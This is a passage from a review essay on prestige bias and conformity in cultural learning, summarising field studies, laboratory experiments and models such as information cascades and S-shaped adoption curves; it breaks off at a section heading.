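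A slightly better practice can easily disappear under these conditions. Suppose 10 percent of the 1,000 people use it and success-biased copying gives it an advantage of half a percent. Egozi and Ram's formula gives it a 63 percent chance of taking over if newcomers consider only success, but a chance of between 10 and 11 percent if α is 0.01, which is hardly better than under random copying. When a practice does take over, though, strong prestige makes it spread faster.

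Using prestige can still help some newcomers. In another version of the model, each newcomer uses whatever weight brings the expected result closest to the best practice. The first newcomers rely mainly on success, while later ones rely more on earlier choices and make smaller errors. Prestige can help the later newcomers because the earlier ones looked at results. But the weights in the simulation are calculated from the true value of the best practice, which real learners don't know. The simulation therefore shows what well-informed weights could achieve, but doesn't show that people would find them.

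The kind of prestige cue also matters. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) compared two simulated populations of 100 people with two possible practices. In one, 10 people had permanently high prestige, as if they held titles. In the other, a person's prestige depended on how often others had chosen them before. When people only rarely switched practices at random, both populations usually settled on one practice for long periods.

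When random switching was more frequent, the population with fixed prestige fluctuated without settling on either practice. The other population still settled on one, but it often switched abruptly, sometimes with more than 80 percent of people changing practice in a single step. Prestige had become so concentrated that one leader's random switch could lead nearly everyone to switch. Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to this concentration and suggest that very unequal fixed prestige could have a similar effect. They consider their second model too extreme to apply directly to real data, because almost everyone in it ended up permanently copying the same person.

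### Whether prestige bias is a separate tendency

If people are especially inclined to learn from prestigious individuals, they might also remember better what those individuals say. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020), in *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments*, tested this with 192 British participants. They read arguments for and against replacing school textbooks with tablets, each attributed to a source with high or low prestige and more or less relevant expertise. Each participant wrote down what they remembered, and the next person in a chain of four read that version. Neither prestige nor the relevance of the source's expertise reliably affected how accurately participants passed on the arguments.

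This is evidence against prestige bias in memory, but not in persuasion. Someone can take a doctor's advice without remembering the doctor's reasons any better than a stranger's. Jiménez and Mesoudi also note that prestige may work differently in such an experiment than in everyday life.

Chellappoo objects more generally that many findings attributed to prestige bias could come from people sensibly pursuing their goals. A pregnant woman in Cambridge might ask her mother and her doctor what to avoid, consult the National Health Service website and stop eating certain soft cheeses. Explaining this doesn't require a special copying instinct, and the Fijian women who learned food taboos from relatives and wise women did much the same.

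Chellappoo also objects that some experiments build part of the theory into their measure of prestige. Chudek and colleagues, for example, treated a person as prestigious because others were watching them. In ordinary life, people often admire someone without wanting to copy them, as many did with Stephen Hawking. In Chellappoo's view, making the theory more flexible does not help. If people use prestige only when it is informative, and can explain why, then prestige bias adds nothing to the idea that people reason about whom to trust.

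A learner can have a goal without knowing who can help her reach it. The woman in Cambridge wants a healthy baby, but she probably cannot check her doctor's knowledge of bacteria in cheese, so she relies on a title and on an institution that other people trust. Prestige helps explain which expert she finds once goal-directed reasoning has led her to look for one. The models of concentration and chance also apply whether people follow prestige automatically or after careful thought, because the models depend only on how much weight people give it.

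This reply defends prestige as an explanation of how practices spread, but it doesn't show that people have an evolved, automatic bias. The match between the measured sensitivity of 2.76 and the simulated value of about 3 doesn't show this either, because the simulation selected for learners who found skilled people, and people might reach a similar value by learning from experience or reasoning well.

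Some evidence does suggest an automatic effect. Chellappoo cites a survey in which Reddit users ranked social influence low among their reasons for voting on posts, although an earlier experiment had found that adding artificial upvotes attracted more upvotes. But votes measure a post's popularity more than its author's prestige. Studies conflict on whether children copy useless actions more often from high-ranking adults.

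A clearer test would be to give people a prestige cue they know is meaningless and see whether they still follow it. Brand and colleagues' control groups came close, since those participants had seen that the early copying was based on random numbers. But the other cue was just as useless, so they lost nothing by looking at the copy counts, and a purely goal-directed person might have looked out of curiosity.

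## Whether prestigious people are skilled, in their own field and outside it

People can become prestigious by chance, so prestige is a useful guide only if skilled people also tend to gain it. To test this, researchers need to measure how much people admire someone separately from how well that person performs. Several field studies have instead asked the same villagers who was respected and who was skilled. The two answers may agree because skilled people earn respect, or because villagers assume that the people they respect are skilled.

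### Hunters and their reputations

Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe (2018), in *A Noisy Signal*, measured skill directly among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, some of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering. They showed people photographs of local hunters and asked them to rank the men from best hunter to worst. Each person ranked only men they had lived with in the previous two years. The final data covered 71 hunters and 67 ranked lists. Most of the hunters also shot nine arrows at a target, pulled a bowstring against a scale, identified recordings of 21 animals and took an eye test.

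Men with better reputations tended to shoot more accurately, pull harder and recognize more animals, but they did not have better eyesight. Together with age, the three skills accounted for 44 percent of the variation in reputation, or 40 percent after adjusting for the number of measures. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the hunter with the better reputation in a randomly chosen pair would do better on the combined measure about 72 percent of the time.

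Reputation was less informative about average hunters. When Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues removed the 27 men with the best and worst reputations, the adjusted figure fell from 40 to 24 percent, and only strength still clearly predicted reputation. People can judge strength without seeing a man hunt, so the result is weak evidence that people can tell average hunters apart by their less visible skills.

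It is surprising that the Hadza can judge hunters at all, because men make 89 percent of their hunting trips alone, and estimates of how often they kill large game range from about once a month to once in three months. Even at the higher rate, an observer who counted only large kills would need about 3,100 days of hunting, or more than eight years, to estimate a man's success rate to within 20 percent. People may use other clues or pool what they know through gossip. When Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues split the lists randomly into two halves, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.89, but the researchers could not tell whether people had formed these opinions independently or picked them up from one another.

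The study shows that a reputation for hunting can reflect real hunting skill. It did not test whether good hunters also receive more deference.

### Respect for skills that have lost their value

Two studies of the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia, looked at this wider kind of standing. In *The multiple dimensions of male social status in an Amazonian society*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2008) had men in one village rank photographs of fellow villagers. Men who ranked higher in producing food, including by hunting, received more respect but had no more influence over community disputes. Men with more schooling, better Spanish and other signs of contact with the outside world had more influence but no more respect. Social support, including having allies, best predicted both respect and influence.

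The study measured perceived hunting ability. People may have ranked a man highly as a hunter partly because they respected him, so the link between prestige and actual skill could be weaker than it looks.

The other study tested knowledge of medicinal plants. In *Young and participative* (2008), a summary on UABDivulga, a Barcelona university's research news site, Victoria Reyes-García and colleagues describe asking Tsimane men to list important villagers and then questioning them about the plants. They found only "weak evidence" that prestige was linked to plant knowledge, and Jiménez and Mesoudi describe the result as no significant link.

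But this is a poor test of whether people admire experts. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that 72 percent of the nominations went to men with formal positions and only 2.5 percent mentioned knowledge, so the villagers had mostly treated the question as one about power. The main measure of prestige counted only nominations for personal qualities, which made up 12.5 percent of the total and left little to analyze. Jiménez and Mesoudi also object that the knowledge test treated the most common answer about each plant as correct, which would penalize an expert who knew better than the majority. However, the study's researchers write in their summary that they checked answers with local experts.

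The two studies are consistent if the Tsimane use different standards for respect and influence. Leadership has passed from shamans to schooled men who can deal with outsiders. Hunting still earns respect, although it matters less than it did. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that such respect may be left over from older values. A young man who copied the most respected villager might then learn a real skill that is no longer much use to him.

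### Admired by the neighbors

Joseph Henrich and James Broesch (2011) studied whom people in three Fijian villages chose to learn from about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. According to Egozi and Ram, villagers preferred people they perceived as more successful or knowledgeable, both in the subject itself and in others. Their choices were concentrated on a few people, as one would expect if villagers largely agree about who is worth learning from.

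These judgments were all people's perceptions, so the study shows which cues people follow but not whether the cues are accurate. If a well-known fisherman also attracts people who want to learn about yams, he may be good at growing them, or his success at fishing may have given people that impression. Older people were more likely to attract learners in some subjects, including medicinal plants. Henrich and Broesch suggest that age matters more for medicinal plants because a healer's results are harder to see than a catch of fish.

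*Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (Brand and Mesoudi, 2019) measured knowledge directly in 30 existing groups in Cornwall, England, including sports clubs, bands and businesses. The five members of each group answered 40 general-knowledge questions alone and then again as a team. They also voted in secret for someone to represent them in a bonus round for a chance to win £500, and rated how much the group respected and admired each member.

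Quiz scores did not predict prestige. Members gave higher prestige ratings to people who already held positions such as team captain, and to those they had earlier named as people they wanted to learn from. But they tended to vote for high scorers, even though no one had seen the scores. They had apparently learned who knew the answers during ten minutes of working through the questions together. They were less likely to choose women, though women's scores were no different from men's.

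Brand and Mesoudi's study shows that a club's most admired members need not know more than others about subjects outside the club's activity, and that their fellow members can notice this when money is at stake. It doesn't show that the groups admired the wrong people, because Brand and Mesoudi did not measure how well people played chess or rowed.

### Why admiration might carry over

Henrich and Gil-White predicted that prestigious people would have influence even outside their own field, an effect often called spillover. They based this on the argument that a learner who cannot tell which of a successful hunter's habits matter should copy all of them.

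Suppose a good hunter has ten habits that a learner lacks. One of them would bring the learner an extra 20 kilograms of meat a month, but the learner cannot tell which. Each habit takes time and effort worth 1 kilogram a month. Copying all ten gains the learner 20 − 10 = 10 kilograms. Copying three at random has a 30 percent chance of including the right one, so it gains an average of 6 − 3 = 3 kilograms. If the hunter had 30 habits and still only one helped, copying them all would lose the learner 10 kilograms, and the learner should copy none. When every habit seems equally likely to be the important one, a learner does best by copying all of them or none.

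This argument supports copying a hunter's habits in order to hunt better, but it gives much less support to taking his advice about boats. His opinions on boats are very unlikely to be what makes him a good hunter, and following them may mean ignoring someone who builds boats well. Henrich and Gil-White's prediction therefore needs the further assumption that evolution gave people a broad tendency to copy those they admire because sorting relevant habits from irrelevant ones was too difficult. They thought this tendency had limits. In one of their examples, someone who defers to a friend with computer skills but isn't interested in hockey has no reason to defer to a good hockey player.

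A rival explanation is that some people are good at many things. Jiménez and Mesoudi mention intelligence, perseverance and self-discipline as traits that could help in several fields. They suggest such traits may partly explain how Arnold Schwarzenegger succeeded in bodybuilding, acting and politics, although his fame probably helped too. If ability is this general, a learner can reasonably treat prestige in one field as evidence of skill in another.

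Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, give figures on how far ability extends across topics. They adapted the four-topic online quiz that Brand and colleagues had used a year earlier. Players' first-round scores on a topic correlated on average at about 0.59 with their second-round scores on the same topic, and at about 0.44 with their scores on a different topic. Of two players picked at random, the one who did better on one topic would therefore do better on a different topic about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the same topic. Some of the correlation between topics may reflect education or effort, since a player who was not paying attention would do badly on everything.

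A correlation of this size makes spillover reasonable only when specialists are hard to find. Suppose prestige follows skill about as closely as it does among the Hadza, hunting skill and boat-building skill are as closely related as knowledge of two quiz topics, and nothing else connects a hunter's prestige to boats. The most admired of 100 hunters would then be about 0.7 standard deviations better than average at building boats. The most admired of five boat-builders would be at least as good, even if boat-builders were on average no better at building boats than hunters.

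### What quiz players and children do

As in the earlier quiz, players who wanted help in the second round could look at how often others had copied each person in the first. This time, everyone could see scores on the current topic during the first round. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan split 397 participants into groups and gave different groups different pairs of cues to choose between.

Players strongly preferred prestige from the current topic. They chose to see copy counts for that topic rather than another topic an estimated 95 percent of the time. They chose them over the combined count for all topics 94 percent of the time, although overall scores predicted later results about as well because they covered four times as many questions. When counts for the current topic were not available, players chose the combined count over another topic's count 92 percent of the time. They chose another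 topic's count over random ID numbers 89 percent of the time, so they did use prestige from other topics when they had nothing better.

Players in this last comparison asked for help on only 7 percent of questions, compared with 14 to 20 percent in the other groups. They may have trusted their own knowledge more than someone else's success on another topic. But their groups took part later than the others and did worse in the first round, when the rules were the same for everyone, with about 39 correct answers out of 60 compared with 44 or 45. The low rate of copying could therefore partly reflect a difference in the players.

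Young children also seem to treat prestige as specific to the kind of activity in which they see it. *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012) reports a second experiment, on 48 children, that followed the one described earlier. The children watched videos in which bystanders paid attention to one of two women, either while both used toys and craft materials or while both chose food and drink. Each child then chose between the two women's ways of using new objects and between their choices of food and drink. Children followed the woman who had received attention about 69 percent of the time in the kind of task where she had received it, but only 52 percent of the time in the other kind, which is close to chance.

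With only about 95 choices of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small spillover. In the first experiment, bystanders had watched one woman play with a toy, and the 23 children then tended to favor her food and drink as well. The estimate of this effect was very imprecise, and the larger experiment did not confirm it.

Chudek and colleagues argue that the pattern counts against a simple explanation based on attention, because children should have copied one woman in everything if bystanders had merely made her more memorable. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, however, argues that the evidence does not establish an inborn bias specialized for particular subjects, at least in children under about five. Few of the children could say what had guided them. Only 22 named one of the women when asked whom the bystanders had watched, and only 12 of those were right.

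Neither experiment tests the copy-everything argument very well. A quiz player copies a single answer and has no habits to sort through, and the children saw bystanders watch a woman but never saw her succeed at anything. Jiménez and Mesoudi propose two more direct tests. If the copy-everything argument is right, spillover should increase when people find it harder to tell what produces success. If general ability explains spillover, it should increase when two tasks depend on the same underlying trait.

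### Celebrities, doctors and influencers

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes follow those who are admired for something unrelated. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite a 2018 study by Steven Arnocky and colleagues, who found that celebrities' opinions influence public acceptance of human evolution. Under the copy-everything argument, people have little reason to follow an actor's views on evolution, since those views do not make anyone better at acting. The actor's general ability is also a weak reason when people could consult a biologist. People may be influenced because they like the celebrity or want to belong to the same group, and neither motive requires believing that the celebrity knows more.

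Doctors who oppose vaccines are a different case, because medicine is the relevant field. In another 2018 study that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, Jiménez and colleagues found that people did not pass on anti-vaccine messages especially well, but that the messages affected vaccination decisions particularly strongly when they came from doctors. The effect on decisions came from an exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not set out to test, so it needs confirmation. The effect is plausible, because a medical title usually indicates knowledge but does not show when its holder disagrees with nearly all other doctors. *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter* documents a similar problem.

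Experiments on online influencers have so far found narrower effects. The plan for one study, *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?*, predicted that people would pass on the same information more often when it came from influencers than when it came from health experts, politicians or relatives. *How does prestige bias affect information recall during a pandemic?* found that people remembered information about a possible treatment better from a prestigious source than from a doctor or relative, but only for some details, including that the source supported the treatment and that it succeeded more often than it failed. These details are the most likely to persuade someone to try the treatment, although the experiment tested memory and not belief.

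General signs of status can also have small effects. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, a prestigious accent made listeners 15 percent more likely to remember each part of a creation story. This was the smallest effect tested, and the story's content mattered more.

*Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* describes an experiment in Kazakhstan in which support from prestigious figures made people less willing to get vaccinated, although the researchers had expected the opposite. It also cites research on herders in Namibia, whose preferences about whom to learn from on vaccination depended more on shared group membership than on medical expertise. Prestigious people may not have influence on a new subject, or even with a new audience, if people distrust them.

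### When spillover is most likely

People rely less on a famous name when they can judge something for themselves. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people liked quotations no better when the researchers attributed them to famous people such as Vincent van Gogh instead of invented names. How much people liked a quotation without a name was a better predictor of how much they liked it with one. In another experiment, people looked at portraits with or without being told that they belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The museum's name had little influence on ordinary viewers, who preferred the more attractive faces, but it made art experts appreciate the pictures more. Experts were probably more concerned with artistic merit, which is harder to judge than how attractive a face is. These experiments measured liking, so they are only indirect evidence about whom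 people would copy.

Spillover also lasts longer when bad advice has no visible consequences. A farmer who follows a hunter's advice on planting can judge it at harvest, though luck also affects the yield. Advice about preventing disease is harder to check. Suppose a disease infects 2 percent of unvaccinated people a year. After ten years, about 82 percent of those who followed a singer's advice to refuse the vaccine would not have caught it, and most would have no personal reason to doubt the singer.

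Finally, spillover should be weaker where people work alongside those they admire. In *BaYaka adolescent boys nominate accessible adult men as preferred spear hunting models*, Lew-Levy, Milks and colleagues (2021) asked 24 boys and young men in a forest community in the Republic of Congo who they would like to learn spear hunting from. The boys were about 17 times as likely to name a father or brother as an unrelated man, and also favored men who lived nearby. Eight of the 47 men in the study were healers or members of the village council, positions that carry prestige. Other men tended to rate these eight as better spear hunters, but the boys were, if anything, less likely to choose them.

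The boys made only 63 choices that the researchers could analyze, so the estimate for prestige is very uncertain. Lew-Levy and colleagues think the boys had little need to rely on prestige, because nearly every man in the community knows how to hunt with a spear. Most of the men the boys named had already taught them.

A singer's fans may have heard every song the singer has recorded, but they have usually never seen the singer grow food, treat an illness or manage money, so they can't tell one another whether the singer does these things well. In a small community, an admired person may be good at several of the things that people there need to do, and neighbors can often see which ones. Jiménez and Mesoudi therefore consider spillover riskier in the digital era. They suggest, as a subject for research, that young people in developing countries may pay more attention to American singers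 and film stars than to nearby adults with skills that suit local conditions.

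## Following the majority

A learner who knows nothing about anyone's skill or reputation can still count how many people follow each practice. Conformists give extra weight to whichever practice is most common.

Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book set out the standard model, and *Model 5*, another of Mesoudi's teaching simulations, works through it. Each learner looks at three people picked at random. If all three do the same thing, she does it too. If two follow practice A and one follows practice B, she adopts A with probability 2/3 + *D*/3. If only one follows A, the probability is 1/3 − *D*/3. The number *D* is the strength of conformity. When *D* is 0, she might as well copy one of the three at random, and when *D* is 1, she always goes with the majority of the three. If *p* is A's current share of the population, averaging over all possible trios gives

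new share = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor is positive when more than half the population follows A and negative when fewer do, so the more common practice spreads. If A has 70 percent and *D* is 1, its new share is 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.784, or 78.4 percent. Counting trios gives the same answer, because all three people follow A in 34.3 percent of trios and exactly two do in 44.1 percent. A's share then rises to 88 percent, 96 percent and more than 99 percent over the next three generations.

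This does not depend on whether A is any good. In Mesoudi's simulations of 1,000 people with *D* at 1, a practice that started with 55 percent of the population nearly always took over, and one that started with 45 percent nearly always disappeared.

### Influence without conformity

A majority can influence people and still shrink. Suppose 70 percent of a village avoids octopus. Half of newcomers would avoid it on their own, but 65 percent do after seeing what the village does. The majority has influenced the newcomers, but it will shrink as they replace the older villagers.

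The best-known experiments on conformity leave open which kind of influence is at work. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line. Dubois (2026) recounts in *The illusion of conformity* that people answering alone were wrong less than 1 percent of the time, but that over a third went along when actors around them all gave the same wrong answer. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007) point out in *Conformists and Mavericks* that a third is too few for conformity in the strict sense. In one series, the actors made up between half and fifteen sixteenths of the group, and the share of participants who joined them was always smaller than the actors' share. These results do not rule out conformity, because the experiments measured how far a crowd can sway people who can see the right answer, and someone choosing an opaque practice has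 no such evidence.

People also follow majorities for different reasons. *Conformity in mate choice* (Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tourist who tries durian, a foul-smelling fruit, because so many local people eat it. The tourist is using the majority as information, while other people conform to avoid punishment or disapproval. The two motives are hard to separate, and both may be present on Yasawa, where most women expected the community to scold anyone who broke a food taboo. If people follow a practice to avoid a scolding, its popularity is weaker evidence that it works.

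### When a majority knows more than its members

Suppose eleven judges must decide which of two options is better. Each is right two times in three, and their errors are independent. The probability that exactly *i* of them are right is

C(11, *i*) × (2/3)ⁱ × (1/3)¹¹⁻ⁱ

where C(11, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* judges from eleven. Adding this up from six to eleven gives the probability that the majority is right, which is about 88 percent. With three judges it would be 74 percent, and with 101 it would be more than 99.9 percent. A learner who can't judge the options at all could therefore do much better by following the majority than by copying one judge.

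By the same arithmetic, the majority will probably mislead her if the judges are usually wrong. If each is right only one time in three, the majority of eleven is right 12 percent of the time. Efferson and colleagues explain that conformity exaggerates whatever tendency people already have. It helps if trial and error has given them even a slight lean toward the better option, but does harm if they share a misconception, as pregnant women in Tamil Nadu may about papaya. The calculation also requires the judges' errors to be independent, which is doubtful for people with the same teacher or AI models trained on similar data.

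A better practice also has to become common before conformity can help it. In the village described earlier, where technique A yields 10 sacks and technique B yields 9, success-biased copying changes A's share by 0.05 × *p*(1 − *p*) each round. If the villagers are also slightly conformist, with *D* at 0.1, and the two effects simply add up, the change becomes

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [0.05 + 0.1 × (2*p* − 1)]

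The term in square brackets is negative when *p* is below 0.25. If 10 percent of the village uses A, conformity outweighs the better harvests and A disappears, whereas a starting share of 30 percent is enough for A to spread to everyone. If *D* were less than 0.05, A would spread from any starting share. Even weak conformity can therefore stop a useful invention from spreading, which matters most when conditions change and the old majority practice stops working.

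### Choosing in sequence

Now suppose the same judges choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analyzed this situation in 1992, as did Abhijit Banerjee.

The first judge follows her own evidence. If the second judge's evidence conflicts with the first judge's choice, he has one piece of evidence on each side. This example assumes that judges who are undecided in this way follow their own evidence. Later judges can then infer exactly what the first two saw from their choices. If both chose A, a third judge whose own evidence favors B has two pieces of evidence for A and one for B, so she should choose A. Because she would choose A whatever she saw, the fourth judge learns nothing from her choice. An information cascade has begun, in which the fourth judge and everyone after that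 are in the same position as the third.

The first two judges are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two judges start again. Each pair is four times as likely to start a correct cascade as a wrong one, so the group settles on the wrong option one time in five. A cascade has begun after four choices about 80 percent of the time, and after ten choices about 98 percent.

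When eleven judges choose in sequence, the majority is wrong about 20 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when they choose independently. The difference is much greater in large groups. The majority of 101 independent judges is almost never wrong, but the majority of 101 judges choosing in sequence is still wrong about 20 percent of the time, because nearly all of them add no information.

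In the model, people have good reason to join a cascade, because those who join are right 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who rely on their own evidence. But by joining, they withhold evidence that would have helped the people after them.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. Suppose everyone is choosing A, and someone publishes a test result that favors B and is as reliable as one judge's evidence. A judge whose own evidence also favors B now has two pieces of evidence on each side and follows her own. Nöbel and colleagues describe diners who crowd into the worse of two restaurants because the first few customers chose it, and who could correct the mistake by reading online ratings. Such mistakes are harder to correct with an opaque practice, because its results may be difficult for anyone to see.

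Cascades occur in the laboratory. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had participants guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn, heard the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct answer. When early guesses favored one urn, later participants usually followed them, as the model predicts. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment and also observed many cascades.

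Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) studied a similar process with music. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with every count at zero.

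In the worlds that showed download counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs were less popular. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. One song, "Lockdown", ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs still rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well. The download counts had stronger effects when the researchers listed songs in order of downloads.

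The music experiment is not a pure test of the cascade model, because visitors could listen before downloading, tastes differed, and a high download count may have affected which songs people tried as much as what they thought of them. But because the experimenters ran the same market eight times, they could see how much of a song's success was due to chance. In ordinary life, people see only one outcome and can easily assume that the most popular option was bound to succeed.

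### Whether people conform in the strict sense

To find out whether people are conformists, researchers need to know how people respond to majorities of different sizes when they have little other information. Efferson and colleagues measured this in 70 students in Zurich, who repeatedly chose between a red and a blue technology. One yielded about 38 points on average and the other about 30, but single payoffs varied so much that it took time to learn which was better. In each group, five students saw their own payoffs. Another six or seven saw only how many of those five had chosen each color.

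Of the 40 students who saw only others' choices, 28 said afterward that they had tended to follow the majority. Their choices fit the conformity model well, with *D* at about 0.38. If four of the five experienced students chose red, the model gives these followers an 88 percent chance of choosing red, compared with 80 percent for an unbiased copier. The other 12 mostly ignored how many students had chosen each color. More conformist students earned more because the experienced students were learning, so their majority was increasingly right. Since following the majority never hurt the followers on average, the experiment cannot show whether they understood that the majority was useful or simply liked to agree with it.

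Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, tested a wider range of influences in four experiments with 255 people. In the first, participants watched apples appear at two sites, decided which site was richer and rated their confidence. They then saw the choices of 4 to 12 other people and could change their minds. They were more likely to switch to an opposing majority when it was closer to unanimous, when it included more people and when they were less confident. Less confident participants were also more often wrong, so they copied when they most needed to. These results show that people used the majority sensibly, but switching more often as agreement grows is not enough to establish strict conformity.

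In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) reported that conformity was nearly universal. In groups of 5 to 11, participants picked the longest of two to six lines, saw one another's answers and then answered again for money. The researchers classified 97 percent of the 74 people they analyzed as conformist to some degree. In a second experiment with only two lines, the figure was 85 or 91 percent, depending on how they allowed for random answers they had mixed in with the real ones.

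These percentages depend on how the researchers defined conformity. They fitted a curve to each person's choices, relating the share of others who chose an option to the person's chance of choosing it. The curve's midpoint is the share at which that chance is 50 percent. They counted a person as conformist if the curve was steep enough, and assumed that the midpoint was the share expected by chance, which is 50 percent for two lines. But when they estimated the midpoint from everyone's combined choices between two lines in the first experiment, it was 75 percent. A participant then had only a 59 percent chance of choosing an option that 80 percent of others had chosen, so a majority of that size would shrink. The percentages therefore show that almost everyone responded sharply to larger majorities, but not that almost everyone would have enlarged them. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest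 that the midpoint was high because participants also trusted what they had seen for themselves.

The number of options made a large difference. With six lines, the midpoint fell to 35 percent, and participants were almost certain to adopt an option that 80 percent of others had chosen. This makes sense because random choice among six lines would give each about 17 percent of the choices. Half the choices is therefore strong support for one of six lines, but only what chance would produce with two. Many practical choices involve more than two options, so experiments with only two may underestimate conformity.

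Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited zoo visitors to answer questions on cards, in words or drawings, and varied the mix of cards already on display. Visitors tended to use whichever form was more common on display, but not disproportionately. The choice had little at stake and no wrong answer, so people may behave differently when they need to find out what works.

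Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) note in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* that laboratory participants can usually see on a screen, instantly and without effort, how many people chose each option, and have little else to consider. Outside the laboratory, a learner has to notice and remember what people do, and may know more about some of them than others. Acerbi and colleagues cite studies in which children did not follow the majority when a smaller group seemed better informed or when the minority's option was more valuable.

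### What an S-shaped curve can show

Researchers who cannot control what people or animals see often look for conformity by plotting the probability that a learner adopts a practice against the practice's share of the population. Unbiased copying gives a straight diagonal line, while conformity gives an S-shaped curve that is below the diagonal when the practice is rare and above it when the practice is common. This curve differs from the S-shaped curve that often describes how an invention spreads over time.

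Acerbi and colleagues tested whether an S-shaped curve could appear without conformists. They simulated populations of 100 under ten conditions. In two conditions without conformists, an S-shape still fit the results better than a straight line. In one, everyone copied a random member of the same group of five demonstrators. Because these five also copied one another, they soon agreed by chance. Everyone else then copied the agreed practice with certainty, even while many in the wider population had not yet adopted it. In the other, everyone preferred one of the two practices.

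Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, reran the simulations and traced the second result to how they were designed. Every run began with the population evenly divided, so the preferred practice was almost always above 50 percent and the other almost always below. Acerbi and colleagues then combined runs in which people preferred different practices, which joined two straight lines of different slopes into something like an S. The shape disappeared when Smaldino and colleagues varied the starting shares. They accepted the result with five demonstrators, but noted that it required a population of at most about 100 and at most about five demonstrators.

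Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, answered that real studies do combine results from different groups, and that small groups with a few leaders are not unusual. They also argued that the curve in a study of great tits could have arisen without conformity. In that study, wild birds learned to open a puzzle box by sliding its door left or right, and disproportionately adopted the more common direction. Acerbi and colleagues withdrew the argument about the great tits in *Author Correction* (2019) because they had misread a threshold for the number of events each bird observed as a total for all the birds.

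Smaldino and colleagues were right about the effect of the starting shares, but the objection about leaders still holds. In a small community where everyone learns from the same few admired people, prestige-biased copying could produce a curve that looks like conformity. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to know whom each person copied.

Even when every member of a group behaves the same way, they may not have copied one another. Dubois simulated groups of animals that adjusted how much they explored purely by trial and error. In roughly 95 percent of cases, every member of a group ended up exploring about the same amount. Sometimes this was because one level of exploration suited the local conditions best, and sometimes because predators were more likely to attack an animal that stood out.

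Newer studies avoid some of these problems by estimating how each individual responds to what it has recently seen. Many use a formula in which the odds of adopting a practice equal the ratio of its users to everyone else, raised to a power *f*. Copying is unbiased when *f* is 1 and conformist when it is higher. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows that even an *f* of 1.1 eventually leads everyone to adopt the practice that was more common at the start. *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food* estimates *f* at 1.67 for young females and 1.95 for young males, but close to 1 for adults. The estimates for young birds are uncertain, with an 86 percent probability that the females were conformist and a 92 percent probability that the males were.

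### Counting people or counting actions

A learner who wants to follow the majority must also decide whether to count people or performances. Suppose two people in a group of five each perform practice A 25 times, while the other three each perform practice B 10 times. Most people follow B, but a learner would see A 50 times and B only 30.

Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, worked out how much this matters. If a fraction *p* of people follow A, and onlookers see each of them do so *r* times as often as they see each follower of B perform B, then A's share of the actions they see is

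*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

If 26 percent of people follow A, the rest follow B, and onlookers see each follower of A three times as often as each follower of B, then A makes up 51 percent of what onlookers see. Conformists who count people will abandon A, while those who count actions will gradually all adopt it. The same thing happens if A's followers are no more active but more noticeable, or if people perform B mostly in private.

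A minority practice can spread even when everyone recognizes that it is in the minority. Suppose 31 percent of people follow A, onlookers see them one and a half times as often as other people, and *f* is 1.5. Learners who count people have a 23 percent chance of adopting A, so it declines. Learners who count actions see A 40 percent of the time and have a 36 percent chance of adopting it. That chance is below 40 percent because they are conformists, but it is above the 31 percent who actually follow A, so A grows until everyone follows it.

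Researchers face the same choice when they measure conformity. Smaldino and colleagues found that comparing each choice with every action since the start of a simulation could produce an S-shaped curve even under random copying. When they counted only the last ten actions, the curve was straight, as it should be. The researchers who studied the great tits counted the actions in the 245 seconds before a bird first opened the box, and later obtained similar results by counting birds instead. But in one local population, most birds opened the box in one direction while most openings were in the other. A conformist newcomer there would have adopted a different tradition depending on whether it counted birds or openings. Researchers do not yet know which most animals, or people, count.

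## How the speed of environmental change decides whether following the majority helps

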